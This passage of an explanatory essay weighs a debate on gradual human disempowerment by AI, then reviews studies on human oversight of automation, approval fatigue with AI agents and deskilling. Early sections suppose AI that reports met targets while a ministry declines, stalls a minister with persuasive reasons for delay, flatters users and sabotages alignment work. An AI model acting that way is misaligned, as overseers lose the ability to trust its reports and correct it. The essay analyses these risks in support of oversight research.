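Kulveit's more important reply concerns whom the AI would serve. An AI that runs a ministry might be loyal to the ministry as an institution, and the minister would then gradually become a figurehead. Or it might be loyal to one person, such as the president. That would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would fight. Kulveit's model for the figurehead is the British monarch. Officials have collected customs in the Crown's name since about the 13th century. Monarchs once had a large say in what to collect and could spend the money.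 Today the tax office still bears His Majesty's name, but he has no real say in what it collects or how the money is spent.

Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power gently. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and the American colonies won their independence in a war. Later kings gave way peacefully, having seen what happened to Louis XVI of France. On this reading, the monarchy is a precedent for the older and more familiar worry about a violent AI takeover, followed by peaceful surrenders.

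The commenter is right about the history. England's landed aristocracy fits Kulveit's argument better. It kept much of its land through the industrial revolution, but the new wealth came from factories that it mostly didn't own, and its influence shrank without a civil war. Still, the aristocrats lost out to other people and stayed comfortable. Most of humanity would probably accept this relative disempowerment if the alternative were absolute disempowerment.

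Davidson asked why ministers who had become figureheads wouldn't notice what was happening and change the AI's goals. An AI loyal to the state should also pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. Both points are strong at the start, because somebody has to tell the ministry's AI what serving the ministry means. They are weaker if that person defines it as meeting a set of targets, such as cases closed and money saved. An AI could meet such targets for years while the ministry got worse at its real job, and a minister who asked how things were going would be told that the targets were being met.

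The two sides also disagree about the links between the economy, culture and the state. Davidson asked why these wouldn't keep one another healthy, since all three start in reasonable shape. A co-author of Kulveit's answered that they could just as easily go wrong together, especially if the idea spread that people should hand power to AI as fast as possible. Jedlička's point about expectations supports Davidson, because alarm about AI could set off an early reaction, much as depositors empty a bank they expect to fail. The links would amplify whatever change came first, good or bad, so it matters whether people own assets before they lose their wages.

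Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the opposing side's story. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs of countries. Their customers prefer AI that flatters them, so the companies stop selling models that give honest warnings. People take up ideologies that make the handover look noble or at least harmless. Hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree to stop, but they distrust one another, and no country will let a rival's AI inspect its own. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, though still unlikely, partly because companies need AI to be truthful wherever they can check its work.

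Much of Davidson's optimism therefore depends on AI advisers and investors staying loyal when no one can check them. But alignment training might change an AI's behavior only in situations like those it was trained on. An adviser that answers honestly about a household budget might not answer honestly about whether a government has lost control of its tax office. This possibility weakens Davidson's reassurance but doesn't refute it, since Davidson already counts misaligned AI as a serious danger. It also means the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

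Davidson also argues that partial alignment wouldn't last. If AI were fairly well aligned, people could set millions of copies to work on aligning it better. If it were badly aligned, it would sabotage that work, and the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. But Davidson grants that there is a middle case, in which the copies might do well on every test people know how to set and still fail to solve the alignment problem.

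### An AI for every citizen

One proposed remedy, recommended by Kulveit and colleagues, is to develop AI representatives that each act for one person and are loyal to that person's interests. Someone whose disability benefit was stopped by mistake could have their representative read the file, find the error and write the appeal the same evening. Today many people in that position give up because the process is long and confusing.

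Kulveit nonetheless doubts that they would be enough, since companies and governments would have AI too, and could pay for better AI. When a person sues a large company today, the company has more lawyers, but they are still human and the person's lawyer may outwit them. A cheap AI model facing the most expensive one might never win. The company's thousand copies would also share one goal, while a thousand citizens' representatives would first have to agree on what to ask for. Kulveit's research group tried to study how AI systems of unequal ability bargain, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money, so the size of this disadvantage is unknown.

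Whether a weaker model can prevail against a stronger one probably depends on the task. A benefits appeal has a right answer, or at least a rulebook, so a weaker model that finds the right rule can beat a much stronger one defending an error. The stronger side should do better in bargaining over a new tax law, because no rulebook determines the outcome.

In a bolder version of the proposal, the government would give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative, and the representatives would debate in a giant parliament under fixed rules. This deals with inequality between citizens, but it needs a government that will pay for the system, keep its own better models out of the debate and obey the result. Kulveit similarly concludes that people would need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful. AI representatives can't replace such a state, though they could help people defend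 it.

### What would tell the two sides apart

Davidson and Kulveit agree about more than their exchange suggests, since both think states will have less reason to serve workers they no longer need. Whether a small elite or nobody controls a benefits office may matter little to a claimant who cannot get an answer from it, but it matters a great deal for the remedy. People facing an elite need limits on its power and a share of the wealth, whereas replacing the people at the top would achieve nothing if no one is in control.

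The best evidence would be how automated institutions respond to orders from the people in charge of them. Suppose a minister orders the AI that runs a tax agency to go easier on small businesses, although this will hurt the agency's collection figures. If Davidson is right, the AI will explain the cost and then comply, whereas if Kulveit is right, it will give the minister persuasive reasons for delay and the policy will barely change. Human civil servants sometimes stall in this way too, so researchers would need to compare what happens to such orders before and after automation.

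A similar test is whether people can control the income they own. Davidson expects income from AI to reach owners who can spend it or move it elsewhere as they please, while Kulveit expects more and more income to belong to people on paper but be outside their control. It would also be informative if AI companies stopped offering models that criticise those companies, as happens in Davidson's darker story.

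The two largely agree on implicit alignment, and none of this would test it. One test would be to track spending on schools and health care in countries where a growing share of government revenue comes from AI. If spending held up in democracies and fell in autocracies, that would suggest votes work even without economic leverage. If it fell in both, Kulveit and colleagues' second claim would look much stronger. Cuts in a single country would prove little, since governments cut budgets for many reasons.

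### When a loss becomes permanent

Davidson sees an advantage in a gradual process because people can watch it and respond, with far more knowledge than they have now. Their ability to respond depends on how much they could still undo by the time they noticed what was happening.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call a loss permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way to get it back. Neither dependence on AI nor a long period without control meets this standard. Even if people have failed to recover their influence by some date, they might still recover it later. To call the loss irreversible, one must explain why each way of recovering that influence would remain unavailable.

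Most people who ever lived had almost no say in their government. Many of their descendants gained one, largely because rulers needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI ended those needs, strikes would lose their force, and revolts would become hopeless once the army no longer consisted of people who might change sides. Voting might survive longest, since holding elections demands little of a government, but a new government would achieve nothing if it couldn't get the machines to follow a different policy.

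Other ways of regaining control depend on preparation. A city can take back control of an automated railway if its contract lets it change supplier, it owns the data and some people still know how the system works. It may lose all three without anybody noticing, because the trains keep running. Sienicki and Sienicki care whether people can still challenge decisions, change the goals and revise the arrangement itself. They don't require people to supervise every action or understand every part.

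Davidson's advice to respond as problems emerge has a limit, because people could lose their leverage well before they lose their formal rights. A country might still have free elections and working courts when it lost the power to change course. The safest time to secure a share of the wealth, or a legal right to replace the machines, is while a strike would still cause disruption.

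## Experiments on people who watch over automatic systems

A legal right to overrule a machine is of little use unless somebody notices when the machine goes wrong and knows what to do. Psychologists have tested how well people do this since the 1940s, using simulated radar screens, cockpits and control rooms. More recent experiments use AI agents that write code or browse the web. Volunteers have often missed the machine's mistakes, but most volunteers in the older experiments were students, and the results for trained crews are less clear.

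### The jobs left over for people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens when the designer of an industrial plant or a cockpit regards the human operator as unreliable. The designer automates as much as possible, and the operator is left to watch the automatic system for mistakes and do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These remaining tasks often include handling emergencies, so the hardest part of the work goes to an operator the designer did not trust with the routine part.

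Taking over from an automatic system is difficult, partly because someone who has only watched a screen for years may have become a beginner again. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with few adjustments and it settles smoothly, but when a beginner does it, the process swings back and forth around the target. If that happens after a fault, the operator cannot easily tell whether the fault or clumsy handling is causing the swings. People also take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

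Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a person who has to take over in an emergency has no time for that.

Bainbridge thought watching was no easier. A company installs a computer because the computer decides faster than a person and considers more factors, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as when a heating system works harder to make up for an open window. The room stays at 20°C, so nobody feels the cold until the boiler reaches its limit.

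Some of the paper's remedies are mechanical, including alarms, alarms that check other alarms, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is cheap and simple. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought that nobody should build the plant if this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. For slower failures, she recommended practice, either on a simulator or by running the process by hand for a short time each shift. Operators at one plant switched it to manual at night when no managers were there to stop them, apparently because they had also concluded that they needed practice.

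### Missing what the machine misses

*Ironies of Automation* relies more on reasoning than on data, but one of its claims about watching comes from a famous experiment by the psychologist Norman Mackworth (1948). To study a problem with the Royal Air Force's radar watches, he asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report when it took a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. A 10% decline matters a good deal on a radar watch, but it falls far short of showing that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible", as Bainbridge concluded from such studies.

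Having other tasks to do may be a bigger problem than boredom. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. For some volunteers the system's reliability stayed either high or low, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were catching far fewer of the missed malfunctions than the others were.

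When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people did it very well, however reliable the system was. But employers who gave operators only that task would lose one of the main savings from automation, which is that the operator can do other work too. The other finding is hard to apply, because a company can't sensibly make its equipment less dependable to keep staff alert. Bainbridge had already warned that operators would stop trusting a system that was made to fail deliberately.

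A machine can also mislead people who are paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to overlook a problem it fails to report, despite other evidence that the machine is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computer aid in a simulated flight with people who had none. The aid, which was very reliable but not perfect, monitored the aircraft and recommended what to do. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 students took part, half of them with the aid. The students who had only their instruments did better.

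*Automation*, which reports a comparison of the same kind, found that people with an aid did modestly better than people without one on events where the aid made no error. An aid that is wrong once in 100,000 decisions could therefore be worth having even if its users almost never catch the mistake. The experiments show that people check a machine less well than they would have watched the instruments without it, but they don't show that the machine should be removed.

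### Stepping back in

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied what happens when an automated system fails completely. Volunteers made navigation decisions on their own, with advice from an expert system (a program that recommends choices), or by leaving the decision entirely to the program. More automation generally left people with a poorer understanding of the situation, and those who understood it less well took longer to decide after the program failed. The researchers thought understanding suffered because the volunteers had been receiving decisions passively instead of working them out.

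Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general version of this finding in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argue that the more a machine does, the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, which pooled 18 experiments. In nine of these, researchers measured how people coped by hand when the automation failed. In five of the nine, people coped worse after more automation.

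The damage seemed greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Designers could apply this to the imaginary benefits office, where an official signs whatever the software decides, by letting the software prepare the file but leaving the decision to the official. But the finding about breakdowns comes from only two experiments, both run by members of the same team, so it is only a reasonable guess.

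Researchers have timed drivers more often than any other backup operators. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of people taking back control from an automated car. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 75 metres. The averages in different experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. People were slower if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road, and quicker if they had already practised a take-over.

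These times measure how long a driver takes to start steering or braking, which may happen before the driver understands the danger. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviewed earlier experiments and found that drivers' awareness of the situation deteriorated when they turned to other tasks, as a highly automated car allows them to do. Drivers of partly automated cars must keep watching the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that they looked away much more often in some studies, but not in all.

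### Students and trained crews

In 14 of the 18 experiments behind the lumberjack effect, the volunteers were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested for the effect in licensed nuclear crews in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full power plant simulator, with varying amounts of computer help. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and their awareness of the situation improved.

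Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant had failed, but the computer helping the crews still worked, and working automation may well make a fault easier to manage. The awareness test covered which readings were important, but not their values at the time. Each condition had eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The operators' ratings also suggested that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

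These criticisms seem right, but they don't provide the missing evidence. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they call the question open. But in *Impact of Automation*, Balfe tested expert operators in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings.

Laboratory tasks could make people look either worse or better at monitoring than they are. People may look worse because a student alone at a screen has no colleague to notice a missed alarm and no years of training. They may look better because volunteers know they are in an experiment and usually meet a failure within the hour, whereas a real operator may wait years for one and has little reason to expect it on any given day. An experiment lasting a few hours cannot reproduce that wait or the slow loss of skill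 that comes with it.

Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict performance in complex systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. They would rather study the complex work itself and draw design principles from it. This advice is sensible for nuclear plants, but they may be too pessimistic about the narrower results, since licensed operators can probably be distracted like anyone else.

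### Checking the work of AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Many agents ask the user for permission before they act. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They are still formally in the loop because they approve each action, but they no longer judge whether it should go ahead.

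Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how much such users miss. They asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

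The volunteers fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an employer would have learned very little by asking them whether they had checked the work properly.

Skill in programming seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and under 6 on those where they missed it. Taking more time may have helped them, but repairing a defect also takes time.

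The success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second. Between the halves, the volunteers saw how their first programs had performed. This feedback may have made them more careful, but practice may also explain the improvement.

A visible failure made people alert, but perhaps only briefly. Volunteers fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task that had failed its checks, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The drop fits the older finding about complacency, and it is discouraging for critical systems, where thousands of correct operations may separate two failures.

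One possible remedy is a better display. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built one for an agent that looks up answers on the web. It listed what a correct answer required, marked which requirements the agent had met, and showed the agent's assumptions. Twelve employees of a technology company judged the agent's answers, half of them with the new display and half with the ordinary one.

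Participants were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the old. The improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. With either display, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The green ticks beside each requirement may have reassured them, although a tick showed only that the agent had recorded the requirement as met. They did find errors faster with the new display.

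Even people who notice a mistake may fail to correct it. In an earlier study by the same team, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct figure.

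People may be more useful in a team where others are checking as well. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments in which a person worked with several AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. Other agents were catching errors too, often by finding problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. Employing a person to catch a small share of the errors may be justified if no agent would have found them.

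Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers build agents to pause at important points, and that employers rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in practice. These ideas are plausible, and Bainbridge had also recommended keeping skills in practice, but the experiments with coding and web agents did not test any of them. Those experiments also used short tasks in which nobody could get hurt, so their results apply more to office work than to control rooms.

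### When people make the results worse

A person watching over an automatic system can also make its results worse by overruling it when it is right.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe the combination as worse than either alone, which is a much more negative claim than the data support. Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better. Combinations also tended to do worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text or images.

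This is bad news for oversight, because AI is improving and running many critical systems is largely a matter of making decisions. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

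The study compared the system with physicians, so it does not show what would happen if a physician supervised the system. But if a physician replaced the system's diagnoses in ten of the hard cases, chosen at random, the number of correct diagnoses would fall from about eight to about four. Overruling the system would help only if the physician could pick out the cases where it was likely to be wrong, and the experiments on silent defects suggest that this is difficult.

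But supervising every decision is only one form of oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last. A person may take over when the machine fails, catch its errors, or work with it so well that together they do better than either could alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' result is about the third aim. Someone employed to stop the trains when a railway's signalling has plainly failed need not be better than the software at routing trains, but they must leave it alone on ordinary days, and its failures must be visible.

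### What a backup operator is worth

A backup operator can lose most of their value as the automatic system improves, even if they never interfere at the wrong moment. Suppose a system fails once in every 10,000 operations, and its operator, who gets plenty of practice, prevents an accident in 90% of these failures. Engineers then improve the system so that it fails only once in 100,000 operations. The operator now rarely has anything to do and, being out of practice, prevents an accident in only 30% of failures.

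| Per million operations | Old system with operator | New system with operator | New system without operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Failures the operator rescues | 90 | 3 | 0 |
| Accidents | 10 | 7 | 10 |

Accidents fall from 10 to 7 per million operations, and the operator still helps, since there would be 10 without one. But the operator used to prevent 90 accidents and now prevents 3. If the job costs €900,000 per million operations, the cost of each accident prevented rises from €10,000 to €300,000. A manager could also point out that dismissing the operator would only return the accident rate to 10, which everyone had accepted under the old system.

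Lost practice accounts for less of this than one might expect. If training had kept the operator's success rate at 90%, he or she would prevent 9 accidents per million operations instead of 3, but that is still a tenth of the old number because so few failures remain. Training can therefore make the backup more useful without restoring the old case for having one. The case for removing the operator gets stronger mainly because the machine has improved, and it would do so even if people lost no skill.

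A small improvement in the machine could be more dangerous than a large one. If failures had fallen only to 50 per million and the operator's success rate had still dropped to 30%, there would be 35 accidents, more than three times as many as with the old system. At that success rate, failures must fall at least sevenfold for the public to be as safe as before. An operator who faced 50 failures would get more practice than one who faced 10, and would probably keep more skill. Still, an owner who automated a system and counted only the machine's failures could make the system less safe without realising.

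The calculation leaves out mistaken interventions. If operators caused three accidents per million operations by stepping in wrongly, this would cancel the whole benefit of having an operator on the new system, though it would hardly have mattered on the old one. The calculation also assumes that all failures are equally hard to handle. Engineers tend to fix the common, well-understood faults first, so the remaining faults may be ones nobody has practised for.

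The 30% in this example is invented, and the real figure would depend on how quickly skills fade and how much practice the owner pays for. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people to do so.

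## Measurements of skill after a machine takes over the work

An ideal study of how fast skills fade after a machine takes over would test people without the machine, give it to half of them for several years while the others carried on by hand, and then test everyone without it again. This would be slow and expensive, so most researchers do only part of it. Some compare people who practise a lot with people who practise little, though the two groups may have differed from the start. Others test the same people before and after a machine arrives, but something else may have changed in the meantime. Randomised trials avoid both problems, but trials of AI have mostly lasted minutes or hours, which is long enough to study learning but too short to study how experts lose their skills.

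Three losses are possible. Deskilling is a measurable fall in what people can do unaided after a machine takes over the work, so it affects only people who once had the skill. A novice who uses the machine from the first day may never acquire the skill, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling". An organisation can also lose the ability to run a system by hand because the people who understood it have left, even if none of them forgot anything.

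### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Stephen Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and three colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, and all had learned to fly by hand. Only two said they at least sometimes flew without both the autopilot and the flight director, an aid that works out how the pilot should move the controls.

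The 16 pilots could still handle the aircraft. On an arrival without either aid, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They did much worse at navigation. When they flew without the computer that normally follows the route, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing with no significant error. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

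Casner's team also secretly disabled the fault warnings and then made some of the instruments fail. All 16 pilots noticed a problem with the altimeter, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. In another test, every airspeed display was wrong, a fault similar to the one that preceded the crash of Air France 447 in 2009. Fifteen of the 16 pilots then set off the stall warning.

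Casner's team had not tested these pilots earlier in their careers and had no comparison group that had kept practising, so the results show what the pilots could not do but not how much skill they had lost. An experiment published in 1971 fills part of this gap. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. Their handling of the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated.

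Haslbeck and Hoermann found more erosion in hand-flying than Casner's team did. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

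The two findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Casner's team counted only large errors, such as being 300 feet off an altitude. Haslbeck and Hoermann scored the average deviation from the approach path, which also reveals rustiness that would rarely endanger a flight. The full title of their paper attributes the erosion to automation, but comparing fleets can't separate the effect of automation from that of making fewer landings.

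### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. On days without it, endoscopists found adenomas in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% in the three months before the software was introduced. The fall is equivalent to missing the adenomas of one patient in 17.

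Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Their detection without AI did not change significantly between the first period and the last.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
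| Colonoscopies | 1,443 without AI | 5,013 over three phases |
| Timing of the later test without AI | While the doctors still used AI on other days | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma of any size | A polyp that the doctor judged to be 5 mm or larger |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |

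The Polish fall may have had another cause. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways, and busier doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel.

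Even with the software on, the study's doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before they began using it. The difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

A related worry is that the doctors' skills might have drifted for reasons unrelated to AI. Budzyń and colleagues reply that such experienced people were unlikely to change much in so short a time. That is reasonable, since the doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average, but it is also a reason to doubt that AI eroded their skills. If AI did cause the fall, the doctors were probably searching less carefully rather than losing the ability to search. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, that relying on AI left the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it.

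The Norwegian result is not conclusive either. Pedersen and colleagues planned their study to detect a rise of five percentage points while doctors used AI, so it could easily have missed a smaller lasting change. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller loss is possible. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

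The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which AI mainly helped doctors find adenomas smaller than 10 mm. Doctors who came to rely on it might start to miss the smallest growths, and the Norwegian measure ignored anything under 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, which also suggests that any loss was limited to less dangerous growths.

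Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may perform worse without AI while they are still using it on other patients, and recover once it is gone. A Japanese study of doctors who were also using AI on some patients makes this less convincing. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In the examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. However, three years of ordinary learning could have offset some decline in their performance.

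Sánchez classifies the evidence for this kind of deskilling as a "signal" from a single study, too weak to show how large or lasting the effect is. That seems right. The Polish result justifies running a randomised trial, but not yet the belief that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

### Learners who have AI from the start

Trainees may even benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. Each then performed 1,000 examinations unaided. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have inspected the bowel for about a minute longer, perhaps because they had learned to look carefully from the software's frequent alerts.

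The 6,000 patients make this difference look statistically very certain, but one unusually careful doctor could account for much of it, because each group had only three doctors and nobody had assigned them to their training at random. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* reports similar evidence from surgery. Trainees who had practised stitching wounds while AI showed them an expert's movements still did better than a control group when they worked without guidance. In both studies, the AI directed the trainees' attention, but the trainees still had to do the work.

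People may learn less when an AI does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Having the assistant did not make people significantly faster at the tasks.

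The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. This is a problem for oversight, since people who check an AI's code need this skill.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers had it write everything. They finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven others asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so these seven may have scored higher because they were more able or more interested.

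*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of AI help. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Students whose version gave hints without giving away the answer solved 127% more practice problems, but did no better on the test than those without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice sessions would have thought both AI groups were learning much faster.

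*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes a later set of trials in which adults lost access to AI without warning. Participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants could ask an AI for the answers. Everyone then did three more problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the rest.

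This comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues had excluded people who did badly on the practice problems, and AI had helped some weak participants pass. In a second experiment, they excluded weak participants with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% for people who had been given AI, 77% for the rest). Those who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints or explanations scored 76%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse once the AI was gone.

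Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to make an adult forget fractions. The participants had probably learned less from the practice problems, or had become used to quick answers and did not want to go back to solving problems themselves. Correct answers earned them no extra money, so they had little reason to make the effort, much less than a grid operator would have in an emergency.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why it is hard to tell how far such results extend to whole careers. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of workers, but they mostly show how people use skills they already have, not whether beginners are acquiring any. Controlled studies can measure whether beginners are learning, but only on a small scale.

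### When the people who understand a system leave

An organisation can lose a skill even if every member of staff keeps theirs. In a hypothetical control room, ten operators can all restart a power grid by hand. One of them retires each year, and each replacement has only ever supervised the software. After five years, there is a 22% chance that neither operator on a randomly chosen shift of two can restart the grid by hand. After eight years, the chance is 62%. Researchers who tested each operator every year would find no deskilling, because the veterans would keep their scores until they retired and the newcomers would never have had the skill.

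Evidence about this kind of loss is mostly indirect. In software development, for example, researchers have asked programmers about their work rather than tested what their companies could still do without AI. In a survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named reduced understanding of AI-generated code as a problem. One programmer interviewed for the study had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology, and could check what the program did but not its code. If that programmer's colleagues knew no more, their company would own a working system that none of its staff could repair without help. However, 19 of the 20 people interviewed said they tried to understand unfamiliar work before handing it to AI.

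AI may also change what junior staff learn from senior staff. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is based on interviews with junior developers. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to write a piece of code, because AI answered such questions. They still asked about the project's conventions, the rules of the business and the overall design. This is somewhat reassuring, because an outside AI is least likely to know these things. But senior staff who no longer hear the small questions may take longer to notice that a junior colleague has misunderstood something important.

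Airlines may face a similar problem as pilots retire. Casner's team warned that their reassuring finding about hand-flying depended on thorough initial training, which all 16 of their pilots had received. We can infer little from it about how well someone who had hardly ever flown without automation would fly by hand.

### How much practice helps

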